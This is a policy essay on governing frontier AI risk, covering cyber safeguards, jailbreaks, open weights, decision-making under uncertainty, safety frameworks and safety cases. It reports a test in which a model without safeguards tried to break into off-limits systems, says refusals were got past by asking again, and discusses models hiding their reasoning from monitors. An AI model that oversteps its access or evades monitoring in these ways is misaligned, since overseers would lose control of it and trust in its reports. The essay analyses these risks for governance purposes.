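To limit misuse by everyone else, OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers (programs that scan for signs of misuse) alongside it, and looks for patterns of abuse afterwards. It applies stricter limits to accounts that look risky. On the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

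A refusal rate of 91.5 percent is not enough without the other layers, because an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, there would be a 59 percent chance that at least one of ten attempts got through. Real attempts aren't independent, however. The classifiers may also catch what the model does not refuse, and ten suspicious requests in a row should draw attention to the account.

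Filters on users' requests also don't help when no user asks for anything harmful, as in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore monitors Astra's own actions and can stop a task midway. In a test modelled on that incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to break into off-limits systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra did so in none.

All of this depends on keeping the parameters secret, because a thief with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters. For Astra, OpenAI isolated its systems more strictly and encrypted its checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training. A rival can also copy some of a model's ability without stealing the parameters, by training another model on large numbers of its answers. This is called distillation, and Anthropic built Fable 5 to detect it.

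### Where the safeguards failed

The Fable 5 jailbreak led the government to issue an order barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter against the jailbreak. The Decoder reports that the filter also rejects harmless programming tasks more often. This is hard to avoid when harmful and useful requests look alike, because a stricter filter stops more maintainers as well as more attackers.

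In another case, militants in northern Yemen used Claude's coding tools while working on guidance software for rockets and missiles, according to a *Washington Post* investigation cited by Digital Trends. Claude blocked many of their requests but not all of them. The group came back for help after a failed test, but never got the weapons to work. The case shows how a determined group can collect help piece by piece, but not how common this is.

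Companies have also lacked a shared standard for rating how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic has been working on one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and OpenAI says it is working on one with industry partners. A government with such a standard might have been able to respond to the June jailbreak without causing a worldwide shutdown.

### The defender's head start

Restricting a model gives defenders time to fix flaws before others can use the same ability without safeguards. How much time they get depends partly on how quickly developers of open-weight models catch up. AISI ran its cyber tests on leading open-weight models and looked for the closed models that did about as well.

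| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Gap in release dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 narrow tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | The Last Ones | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

AISI's headline estimate, which covers only cyber ability, is that open models lag by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. AISI trusts the results on narrow tasks more because the comparison on ranges rests on fewer tests. Both comparisons may slightly overstate the lag because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models.

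Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If the same lag held, an open-weight model would match it between August and November. But AISI compared open models with closed models that came before the jump in capability seen in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it does not claim that open models will make that jump after the same lag.

The Decoder reports that a later test by AISI and its American counterpart found the open-weight Kimi K3 better than GLM-5.2 at developing attacks but far behind the leading American models. This is consistent with the estimated lag, because a model can be only a few months behind the frontier and still be much less capable if the frontier has just advanced sharply. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that developed Kimi K3, had planned to publish the model's parameters at the end of July, less than four months after Mythos Preview appeared.

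Defenders don't have the full window to install fixes, because finding flaws and writing the fixes takes up part of it. If the window lasts six months and a company spends one month getting access, two finding flaws and two writing fixes, its customers have one month to install them. Releasing a fix can also alert attackers to the flaw. Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Once such models are widely available, an organisation that takes weeks to install updates will be exposed for most of that time.

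The window could shorten further if someone stole the model's parameters, a rival trained on its answers, or another developer released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, so Anthropic alone could not have decided how long its model's abilities stayed scarce.

A head start helps less in biology, where Fist and Khan warn that defences might not be ready in time. Delaying access to dangerous biological capabilities is still useful, but people may be no better protected after a six-month delay.

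### Who is left out

After the June suspension, Mythos 5 returned first to American organisations that the government had approved. A hospital in Portugal that writes its own software could face the same attackers without access to the strongest tool. It could use Fable 5, whose filters might reject legitimate security work, or an open-weight model several months behind.

Organisations outside the programme get some of the benefit. If an approved company finds a flaw in a widely used operating system, everyone who installs the fix is safer, including hospitals. But nobody in the programme is likely to examine a hospital's own code.

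Developers also have a commercial interest in deciding who counts as a defender. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. A large customer may therefore gain access more easily than a volunteer who maintains software that thousands of companies use for free. Published admission rules, a right of appeal and free places for maintainers of widely used software would help.

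### Publishing everything to stop the race

If a developer's lead depends on secrecy, publishing everything should remove the reason to race. Gan examines an ideal form of open source in which every developer publishes its capability findings at once, so that they all share the same frontier.

When three developers share a frontier, research that would have brought one developer's finish forward by a month instead brings everyone's forward by a third of a month, without improving anyone's odds. The developer gets a third of the monthly benefit, r/3, and bears a third of the value of a month, V/3, in added hazard. Because both are divided by three, it accepts another month of delay whenever V is at least r, just as under a common rule. In Gan's baseline, the threshold for V falls from 8.25 percent a month to 0.25 percent.

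Gan notes that real releases fall short of this ideal. Developers keep some research private, which gives them a reason to speed up again. They also publish after a delay. With his baseline numbers, a three-month head start over two equally matched rivals raises a developer's chance of winning from 33 to about 38 percent, so some of the competition returns. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

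His model also covers only the danger from AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, and leaves out criminals and hostile states that use what the developers publish. The calculation below adds them to his baseline. It assumes that publication, and only publication, creates a constant monthly risk of catastrophic misuse, which would also wipe out every developer. The misuse rates are invented because nobody has measured them.

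| Case | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full publication, no misuse | 69 months | 6% |
| Full publication, misuse hazard 0.5% a month | 55 months | 33% |
| Full publication, misuse hazard 2.5% a month | 37 months | 73% |
| Racing in secret | 18 months | 75% |

Misuse does more damage here than its monthly rate suggests because publication slows development, leaving more months for someone to misuse the findings. Developers respond by hurrying a little, which adds to the other danger. Publication still does better than racing until the misuse hazard reaches about 2.5 percent a month, or roughly one chance in four each year. Someone who thinks the misuse risk is well below that, and who accepts Gan's other numbers, has a reason to favour openness on safety grounds alone. A lower estimate of the danger from racing would lower this limit.

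Gan describes much more than publishing a finished model's parameters. A company can release parameters while keeping its training methods private, and the leading open-weight models have consistently trailed the best closed models on AISI's cyber tests. Releasing open-weight models therefore spreads dual-use capability without giving the leading developers much reason to slow down.

### The dispute over open weights

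The best argument for open weights is that nobody can take them away. In June 2026, one government's order cut off Fable 5 users worldwide for more than two weeks. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own computers can keep working through such an order, and it never has to send patient data to the developer. It can also adapt the model to its systems and pay only for the computing. Researchers can study the parameters directly, which some safety work requires, including some of AISI's. Open release also prevents a few companies and their governments from deciding who may defend themselves.

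The fact that nobody can take open weights away is also the best argument against them. When Anthropic learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak, it could suspend the model, add a filter and release it again. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a safer version, but the old copies will keep circulating. The developer's filters and monitoring don't cover copies that other people run on their own computers. When the two government institutes tested Kimi K3, its safeguards blocked neither attack development nor offensive operations, and AISI got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again a few times.

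The risk of releasing an open-weight model depends on how dangerous the model is and whether defenders have prepared. A model that trails the frontier by six months adds little danger if defenders have already used stronger models to fix the flaws it can find, but much more if they have spent those months waiting for access. A developer that doesn't know whether defenders are ready can keep the parameters private and publish them later, but it can't reverse a release. This favours delaying the release of models with new and serious capabilities, but not withholding them forever.

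Delaying a model's release is harder to justify if the developer doesn't use the time to strengthen defences. The developer should at least give maintainers of widely used software access to the model, and track how many of the flaws they find get fixed. The case against release is stronger if the model can help with biological weapons, because defences may still be missing after the six-month delay.

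## Choosing rules when the probabilities are unknown

How long a developer should hold back a dangerous model depends on how dangerous later models will be and how soon they will arrive. Experts disagree too widely about both for a rule to be based on a single forecast. Planners of flood defences and climate policy face a similar difficulty and have developed ways to choose a policy without first agreeing on the probabilities.

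### How far apart the estimates are

The surveys mentioned earlier give a median date of 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Fist and Khan cite a simple forecast by METR in which AI performs more than 99 percent of AI research and development tasks by 2032. These are different milestones, and AI could reach the second long before the first. If a government needs six years from now to set up a regulator for automated AI research, the regulator will be ready about fifteen years early if that automation comes in 2047, but only just in time if it comes in 2032.

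Estimates of the danger given so far also vary widely, from AI researchers' medians of 5 to 10 percent, to the Delphi panel's 16.6 percent for competitive dynamics, to the AI Futures Project's 75 percent for a takeoff at full speed. These estimates describe different events, so averaging them would be meaningless.

Better measurement should narrow the disagreement, but testers are struggling to keep up. Fist and Khan give a doubling time of seven months for the length of engineering tasks that models can complete. AISI's two estimates for cyber tasks were 8 months and 4.7 months. If the 8-month doubling time held for two years, models could complete cyber tasks 8 times as long as before, while a doubling time of 4.7 months would make them 34 times as long.

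Test scores could be too low or too high. AISI has few tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, so a model that can manage ten hours of work might get the same score as one that can manage a hundred. But Bengio and colleagues report that test results often seem to overstate how useful a model is in practice.

### Acting early and waiting for proof

AI changes faster than researchers can study its effects, which creates the evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe. Their own report, for example, came out in February 2026 and used evidence published before December 2025, so it missed both Mythos Preview and the summer's break-ins.

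Governments can also act too fast. The June order on Fable 5 shut the model down worldwide over a jailbreak that Anthropic could address with a new filter.

Good evidence about AI's risks could take a very long time to gather. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares AI with nuclear power, where regulators can quantify a limited set of accidents that might damage a reactor core. AI has a much wider range of possible harms and no comparable record. He thinks mature risk management could take decades, and that solid answers about some risks may be impossible until models that clearly pose them exist. This counts against both halting AI and postponing all regulation until the science is ready.

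### When forecasts are not enough

Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019) distinguish four levels of uncertainty in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*. At the first, the past is a good enough guide, as with rubbish collection. At the second, people can assign probabilities, as when they choose a supermarket queue. At the third, they can list a few plausible futures but not their probabilities, as when they keep an umbrella in the car. At the fourth, called deep uncertainty, there are many plausible futures or nobody knows what to expect. AGI belongs at this level because people disagree even about whether delay lowers the risk.

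The Channel Tunnel is an example of a failed forecast. Most studies did not account for competition from cheap airlines and price cuts by ferry operators. The tunnel opened in 1994, and twenty years later it still carried fewer passengers than planners had predicted.

Climate researchers disagree about whether to give probabilities in such cases. Some say the science can't support them. Others reply that if experts give no numbers, everyone else will make up worse ones. Both arguments apply to AI. There is little evidence for any particular estimate of the chance of catastrophe, but having no estimate makes it easier to justify developing AI quickly.

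### Three policies in two possible worlds

A small example shows how the main methods differ. In a mild world, developers can build AGI at full speed without disaster. In a dangerous world, the same speed probably leads to catastrophe. A government can allow full speed, impose a fixed slowdown, or let development continue until a trigger requires developers to slow down. A trigger is an observation, fixed in advance, after which someone must take a stated protective step. The losses below are invented and include benefits that people miss because of delay.

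| Policy | Loss in the mild world | Loss in the dangerous world | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Fixed slowdown | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| Brake on a trigger | 10 | 40 | 20 |

If the government knew the probability p of the dangerous world, it could choose the policy with the lowest expected loss. Full speed has an expected loss of 100p, the slowdown 30 − 10p and the trigger 10 + 30p. The trigger is best when p is between about 14 and 50 percent. Two officials who estimate p at 20 and 45 percent can therefore agree on the trigger without resolving their disagreement about p.

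Officials whose probability estimates are further apart would still disagree. Full speed has the lowest expected loss at 5 percent, and the fixed slowdown has the lowest at 75 percent. But the trigger's expected loss is close to the best policy's in both cases, 6.5 higher at 5 percent and 10 higher at 75 percent. Full speed's expected loss at 75 percent is 52.5 higher than the slowdown's.

A very cautious government could ignore the probabilities and minimise the worst possible loss. The worst losses under the three options are 100, 30 and 40, so it would choose the fixed slowdown, with a worst loss of 30, even if everyone were 99 percent sure that the world was mild. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which deals with climate economics, says that such decisions are often too conservative.

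Minimax regret is less extreme. Regret is the gap between how well a policy does and how well the best available policy would have done in the same world. In the notation of *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the regret of action c in state s is

max over d of w(d, s) − w(c, s),

where w is welfare and d runs over all the available actions. The rule is to choose the action whose largest regret is smallest. In the dangerous world the smallest loss is 20, so full speed has a regret of 100 − 20 = 80 and the trigger 40 − 20 = 20. In the mild world the trigger's regret is only 10. Its largest regret is therefore 20, the lowest of the three.

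Under minimax regret, adding an option that nobody would choose can change which of the other options wins. Suppose someone proposes a complete ban, with a loss of 60 in the mild world and 0 in the dangerous one. The ban would not be chosen, because its largest regret is 60. But it lowers the best achievable loss in the dangerous world from 20 to 0, which raises the trigger's largest regret to 40 and leaves the slowdown's at 30. The slowdown now wins instead of the trigger. A lobbyist could exploit this by adding options to the list.

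Analysts can also combine the methods. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) uses expected values for the uncertain numbers within each climate model, then applies minimax regret across 100 differently structured models, which favours faster emissions cuts. The same approach could suit AI, where testers may be able to estimate a test's error rate even if nobody agrees on the probability that the world is dangerous.

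### The value of being able to change course

The trigger does well because it lets the government choose after learning something. Suppose the chance of the dangerous world is one in three. The slowdown, the better of the two fixed policies, has an expected loss of 26.7. The trigger has an expected loss of 20, so the ability to respond reduces the expected loss by 6.7. A government that knew from the start which world it was in would have an expected loss of 6.7, which is 20 less than the slowdown's.

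This kind of benefit is called option value, and it is largest when a mistake is hard to undo, as with publishing a model's parameters. The same reasoning can favour speed. If a slowdown gave a rival state a permanent lead, the country that slowed down could not catch up later.

Keeping an option open also takes work. A government can't order a slowdown on short notice unless it knows who is training large models and has the legal power to stop them.

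### Robust decision making

Real choices involve far more than two worlds. Robust decision making, or RDM, is a method for comparing policies across thousands of them. It grew out of work by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes at RAND, an American policy research organisation. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as using computers to reach better decisions rather than better predictions. Applied to AI, it would work roughly as follows:

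1. The parties list their goals, the policies they might adopt, the facts they are unsure of, and one or more models that connect these. They don't have to agree on probabilities.
2. A computer runs every policy through many combinations of assumptions, such as fast or slow progress, reliable or unreliable tests, and cautious or reckless rivals.
3. Analysts look for the conditions under which each policy fails. A trigger might fail whenever models improve faster than a regulator can respond.
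4. The parties compare the trade-offs and ask whether the conditions that defeat a policy are plausible enough to worry about.
5. They redesign the policy to fix its weaknesses and run the test again.

This helps most at the fourth step. People who can't agree on the chance of catastrophe might still agree that a certain trigger is unsafe because tests miss too much. In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) hopes that such methods can repair broken conversations between experts, decision-makers and the public.

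RDM often looks for a policy that does acceptably well in as many futures as possible, even if it is rarely the best. The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine this norm, called robust satisficing, in *Tough enough?* (2020). In the table, if any loss up to 40 is acceptable, both the slowdown and the trigger pass in both worlds. If the limit is 30, only the slowdown does. The result therefore depends heavily on the limit, and people who disagree about the value of the outcomes will also disagree about where to set it.

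Robust decision making (RDM) has already been applied to AI's economic effects, though only as a research exercise. *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025) tested 81 packages of incentives and disincentives for automation across thousands of simulated futures. Whatever the goal, the best-performing packages all included strong incentives to improve processes that machines already perform. The study covers growth and inequality, not catastrophic risk. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers and governments should use RDM for safety, but does not simulate the proposal.

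### Why a trigger needs a good test

The trigger's advantage in the example depends on noticing danger in time. If detection is poor and the trigger's loss in the dangerous world rises from 40 to 80, its largest regret is 60, twice that of the fixed slowdown. Another option then has a lower expected loss at every value of p, because the trigger beats full speed only when p is above 33 percent and the slowdown only when p is below 25 percent.

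To see how reliable the test has to be, suppose the loss in the dangerous world is 40 when the trigger works and 100 when it misses the danger. If it misses with probability m, its average loss there is 40 + 60m, which reaches 80 when m is two in three. Under the regret rule, the trigger loses its advantage over the slowdown at a much lower miss rate, one in six.

The larger the possible disaster, the less often the trigger can be allowed to miss. If a miss causes a loss of 1,000 and the slowdown still limits the loss to 20, the slowdown becomes the better choice once the trigger misses more than about one time in a hundred. Someone who thinks AGI could end civilisation therefore has good reason to distrust a trigger with an ordinary error rate, while someone worried about serious but recoverable accidents can accept a much less reliable one.

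False alarms also matter, but less in this example. The trigger's loss in the mild world could rise from 10 to almost 30 before the slowdown became the better choice under the regret rule.

### How to design a trigger

Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018), in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, developed a method for timing triggers for the Dutch flood protection programme. They start from the date when the present defences will no longer be good enough and subtract the time it takes to study, prepare and build the next ones. The decision has to come before that earlier date.

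An AI trigger needs the same margin. Suppose experts believe that a model becomes dangerous when it can complete 40-hour tasks. Safeguards take six months to prepare and testers check models every three months, so up to nine months could pass between a model crossing the trigger and the safeguards being ready. The trigger level should then be no higher than

40 / (E × 2^(9/d)) hours,

where d is the doubling time in months and E is the factor by which the test might understate the model's ability. The 40 hours, the schedule and the values of E are invented, but the doubling times are AISI's two estimates for cyber tasks.

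| Doubling time | Trigger level if the test is accurate | Trigger level if the test may understate ability by a factor of 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 months | 18 hours | 12 hours |
| 4.7 months | 11 hours | 7 hours |

If a developer planned for the slower rate and the faster one turned out to be correct, its safeguards could be ready nearly four months late. AISI had only six tasks longer than 8 hours, so every trigger except the 7-hour one would require a better test first.

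No margin of this kind will work if progress becomes fast enough. Fist and Khan can't rule out that automated research would produce jumps as large as Mythos Preview's weekly or even daily. A trigger for that danger would have to respond to an earlier sign, such as the share of research that AI does without supervision.

Haasnoot and colleagues distinguish signs of outside change, such as rising seas, from signs that a policy is failing, such as flood damage. Signs of outside change usually appear earlier, while signs of failure may persuade people more easily. For AI, test scores and compute are signs of outside change, and break-ins are signs that a policy is failing. A good system would use both kinds, because it may be too late to prepare once everyone has been convinced by a serious incident.

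Weak evidence of danger can justify modest steps before there is enough evidence to justify drastic ones. When signs emerged that the sea might rise faster than its plans assumed, the Dutch programme ordered more research but did not speed up construction. Similarly, an inconclusive test result could justify more frequent testing and tighter security before it justified a halt.

Some test results will be inconclusive, and the rule has to state in advance what happens then. If development pauses by default, developers have a reason to improve tests that can't detect danger, because better tests would let them resume; they have little reason to do so if development continues anyway. But if any doubt were enough to require a pause, any critic could stop any model, so the rule should also define what counts as a conclusive result. It might require that the test include tasks the model fails and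 that outside testers have tried to draw out the model's full ability. Existing products could stay on sale while the question remains open.

Triggers should also have review dates, since a threshold set today may be out of date in a year. Mengesha warns that monitoring without steady funding becomes occasional check-ins that give no useful warning. Making rules expire on a fixed date unless someone renews them would prevent quiet neglect, but it could also remove protection by accident. It is safer to keep the old rule in force until officials publish a decision on the new one.

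Rules for relaxing safeguards are as necessary as rules for tightening them. Mengesha points out that false alarms damage a system's credibility and create pressure to lower its standards. If a restriction that proves unnecessary can't be lifted in an orderly way, its opponents will try to abolish the whole system. A sensible rule could tighten safeguards after one worrying result but relax them only after two independent teams have cleared the model. If each team wrongly clears a dangerous model 20 percent of the time, both will do so only 4 percent of the time, provided their errors are independent.

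A developer could also ask to relax its safeguards because a rival has none. Relaxing them may help it keep its customers, but it doesn't make its model safer. Mengesha criticises a provision of this kind in Anthropic's policy.

### What others will do when the trigger fires

Even a well-designed trigger can fail if nobody knows who should act. Mengesha proposes a public registry of plans for specified emergencies. One such emergency might be a model that copies itself outside its developer's systems but fails to improve itself further. AI developers, cloud companies, government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure would file what they intend to do, at what threshold and with what resources. Officials could then look for gaps between the plans, and a company could forfeit a bond if it did not act on its own trigger.

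Uncertainty about how others will respond can be enough to undermine cooperation. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could jointly pay to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they did not know where the danger threshold lay, or how bad the consequences would be, contributions collapsed, even among players who preferred to cooperate. An agreed trigger gives everyone a definite point at which to act, but it can't remove the uncertainty about the real danger, and a developer that thinks the trigger is set too low will still be tempted to ignore it.

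### Starting with imperfect rules

Karnofsky argues that developers should create safety rules the way they create software, by releasing an early version and improving it. He is writing about "if-then commitments", which are promises to add certain protections if a model shows certain abilities. The early ones were often vague and poorly justified, and developers such as Google DeepMind described theirs as exploratory. Karnofsky thinks critics should worry less about this lack of rigour and more about how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the questions they left open.

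His approach lets developers learn by using the rules. A company that promises to test for biological risks soon finds out which tests it lacks. But software companies can learn from their failures because most are small. Iteration is therefore a reasonable way to handle false alarms and near misses, but a poor way to discover how much security would have prevented a catastrophe. Frequent revision is also a weak sign of progress unless outsiders can see whether each version is stricter or looser than the last.

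Fist and Khan apply similar reasoning to government. Despite substantial uncertainty, they want the United States to prepare now so that it could slow automated AI research later if the danger proved serious. They favor "low-regret" steps, which have little downside if the risk turns out to be overblown. They add that good preparation might let AI advance faster and spread more widely.

Better tests are a good candidate. In the example, suppose preparation lowers the trigger's loss in the dangerous world from 80 to 40. Someone who puts the chance of that world at 25 percent should be willing to pay up to 7.5 for this preparation. Someone who puts it at 10 percent should pay nothing, because full speed is the best choice with or without it. The second person would oppose the spending, but would lose little if the government went ahead at a small cost.

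*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) similarly recommends that policymakers be able to act early and scale up their response, and that regulation change as conditions do. But powers created for an emergency can outlast it, which is another reason to include review dates.

### Precaution, delay and lobbying

Critics of precaution object that people can invoke it against anything. Advocates of slowing down can describe a world in which speed kills everyone, while their opponents can describe one in which slowing down hands AGI to a hostile state. Comparing regrets at least requires putting both scenarios in the same table. Suppose we add a third world, in which a rival state exploits any delay, with invented losses of 20 for full speed, 120 for the fixed slowdown and 60 for the trigger. The largest regrets become 80, 100 and 40, respectively. The trigger is still best,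 but the fixed slowdown falls from second to last.

This answer is only partly satisfactory because someone has to choose which worlds go in the table, and one sufficiently terrible imaginary world could dominate the result. In RDM's fourth step, analysts check whether the conditions under which a policy fails are plausible. This is meant to prevent the problem, but it requires some of the judgement about probability that the method was designed to avoid.

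Another objection is that delay also harms people. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares an economy that adopts AI agents with one that limits AI to tools. From 2025 to 2045, the economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points faster a year on average. If the tools-only economy grew 2 percent a year, adopting agents a year late would leave the economy about 3.6 percent smaller in every later year. People would also die of diseases that earlier AI might have cured.

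RAND's scenario assumes that developers have already solved the safety problem, so its estimate of the cost of delay leaves out any benefit from reducing the danger. If a catastrophe would destroy the whole economy, a year's delay is worth its economic cost if it raises the chance of avoiding one from 80 to 83 percent. The case for delay is even stronger when measured in lives. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AGI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would mean 6 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people would cause more than 1,300 times as many, so delay would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of that catastrophe by more than 0.075 percentage points.

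This reply assumes that delay lowers the risk, but it may not. If developers waste the extra year, or a less careful rival uses it to take the lead, the delay harms people without protecting them. This is the best argument for a trigger over a fixed slowdown, since a trigger imposes most of its delay when there are signs of danger.

Flexible rules also invite lobbying, because every review gives companies a chance to weaken them. A fixed rule gives companies fewer chances, but they can lobby just as hard while legislators are writing it, and they will soon request exemptions once it is outdated. Mengesha notes that companies also resist precise triggers, because vague ones leave more room to bargain with regulators. A rotating panel of independent experts could set the scenarios and audit standards, as he proposes for his registry. Publishing the evidence for every change would also help,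 although developers will want to keep some of it secret. The outsiders best able to judge that evidence may also have worked for the developers or hope to.

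## What a single developer can commit itself to

A developer can adopt triggers without waiting for a law or for its rivals. It usually does so in a safety framework, a published policy that links levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. The weakness is that the developer writes the framework, judges its own compliance and can rewrite the framework when a promise becomes burdensome.

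### The parts of a safety framework

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a good example. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, the company deals with the danger from automated research as follows:

1. It names the hazard. AI that does the work of top research teams could speed up weapons development, and AI itself, faster than governments can respond.
2. It defines a level of capability. Models reach it if they could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.
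3. It tests for that level by comparing the pace of progress with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much.
4. It describes the safeguards. A developer at this level should be able to argue convincingly that no user, thief or insider, including its own chief executive, could use the model to cause a catastrophe, and that the model is unlikely to cause one by itself.
5. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether to go ahead.
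6. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and discloses where it has removed information.

Step 4 is only a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic plans to work towards it but does not promise to meet it alone.

Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If better algorithms and more compute used to multiply effective training power by 9 each year, doubled progress would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9). METR's estimate of 1.9 for the growth of Anthropic's benchmark scores is close to the doubling threshold, and its confidence interval includes values above and below that threshold. Benchmark growth is not quite the quantity used in the policy, but Anthropic's strictest commitments could depend on a difference too small for current methods to detect.

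The July version also settled a dispute over what counts as crossing the threshold. Anthropic does not consider it crossed if AI greatly speeds up research while other sources of progress run out and the overall pace stays the same. It reasons that such a trend may continue without accelerating.

### Who decides, and how rivals affect the decision

The table compares Anthropic's policy with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The entries on rivals for OpenAI and DeepMind come from the two companies' own 2025 frameworks. The rest of the DeepMind column and the role of OpenAI's advisory group come from the 2025 edition of *All the lab's AI safety plans*.

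| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, 2025–2026 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, after evaluation by a Safety Advisory Group; a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has oversight | Internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council |
| What happens at a dangerous level | The company analyses the risk and follows its own safety plan | Work on the model must meet stricter security standards | The company prepares a response plan for those bodies to approve |
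| How rivals matter | Some promises to delay apply only if Anthropic is ahead or its rivals are equally careful | The company may relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones | The company warns that one developer's security measures achieve much less if others don't adopt them |

OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the exception only if the company confirms that the danger has really changed, announces the adjustment and checks that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. In August 2026, the company was considering changes to the framework, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.

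A framework can force a developer to change how it works. When OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might have reached its Critical level in cybersecurity, it extended its strictest monitoring to all use of the model with software tools. Under the new rules, staff who receive a serious alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds about 20 percent to the compute needed to run the monitored models. Many Astra workloads had to wait until OpenAI moved them to more secure systems.

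### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Until February 2026, the company promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Keeping that promise could have required it to stop while they continued.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but turned some future ones, such as security against the most capable state hackers, into recommendations for the industry. The new version also added the Risk Reports and a roadmap of non-binding safety goals. GovAI's initial reaction was "rather negative".

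Anthropic's main reason was that overall risk depends on what every developer does. If careful companies stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post by the person who led the rewrite, says the policy was also changed because some of the old requirements had been distorting Anthropic's safety work. It also says that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to pause alone, and that the company was responsible for that impression.

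In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, a critic replied that this was more than an impression. The critic argued that the old text clearly set out when Anthropic would pause, with no exception for rivals' behaviour, so making the promise conditional was a massive change. The critic is right about how much changed. Anthropic's argument may still justify the change, but it also applied in 2023, when the company made the promise.

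The new policy includes two conditional promises to delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the automated-research threshold:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

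Neither promise covers a close race with a careless rival, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. The second is also easy to escape, because one careless rival is enough to release the developer from it. If each of four rivals had an independent 80 percent chance of being able to make a strong safety argument, there would be only a 41 percent chance that all four could.

A conditional promise to match other firms' restraint could still help if it is credible. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm's restraint depends on what it expects the others to do. Anthropic can also still pause voluntarily, as it did in November, but outsiders can't plan around a pause that the company may not choose.

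### Safety cases

Both Anthropic and OpenAI now rely less on fixed lists of safeguards and more on arguments that their safeguards are sufficient. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy.

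A safety case divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. For example, the main claim might be that a model will not secretly work against its developer. The evaluation group Apollo Research is testing four supporting claims at OpenAI: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests don't bring it out, that the model has not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

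The claims are not equally important. If monitors can't detect the reasoning, a clean record of internal use may mean only that the model hid what it did. Confidence in the whole case can also be much lower than confidence in each claim. Suppose the case needs all four claims, and an assessor is 90 percent sure of each. The chance that all four are true is 66 percent if they are independent, and could be from 60 to 90 percent if they are not.

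OpenAI published guidelines on 29 September 2026 for making the case that training a frontier model is safe. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that they cover alignment, containment and monitoring during reinforcement learning. Under the guidelines, developers should avoid rewarding models for exploiting flaws in their tasks, test their own containment systems by attacking them, and keep records that nobody can alter. They should also prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model graded on its reasoning could learn to hide what monitors need to see.

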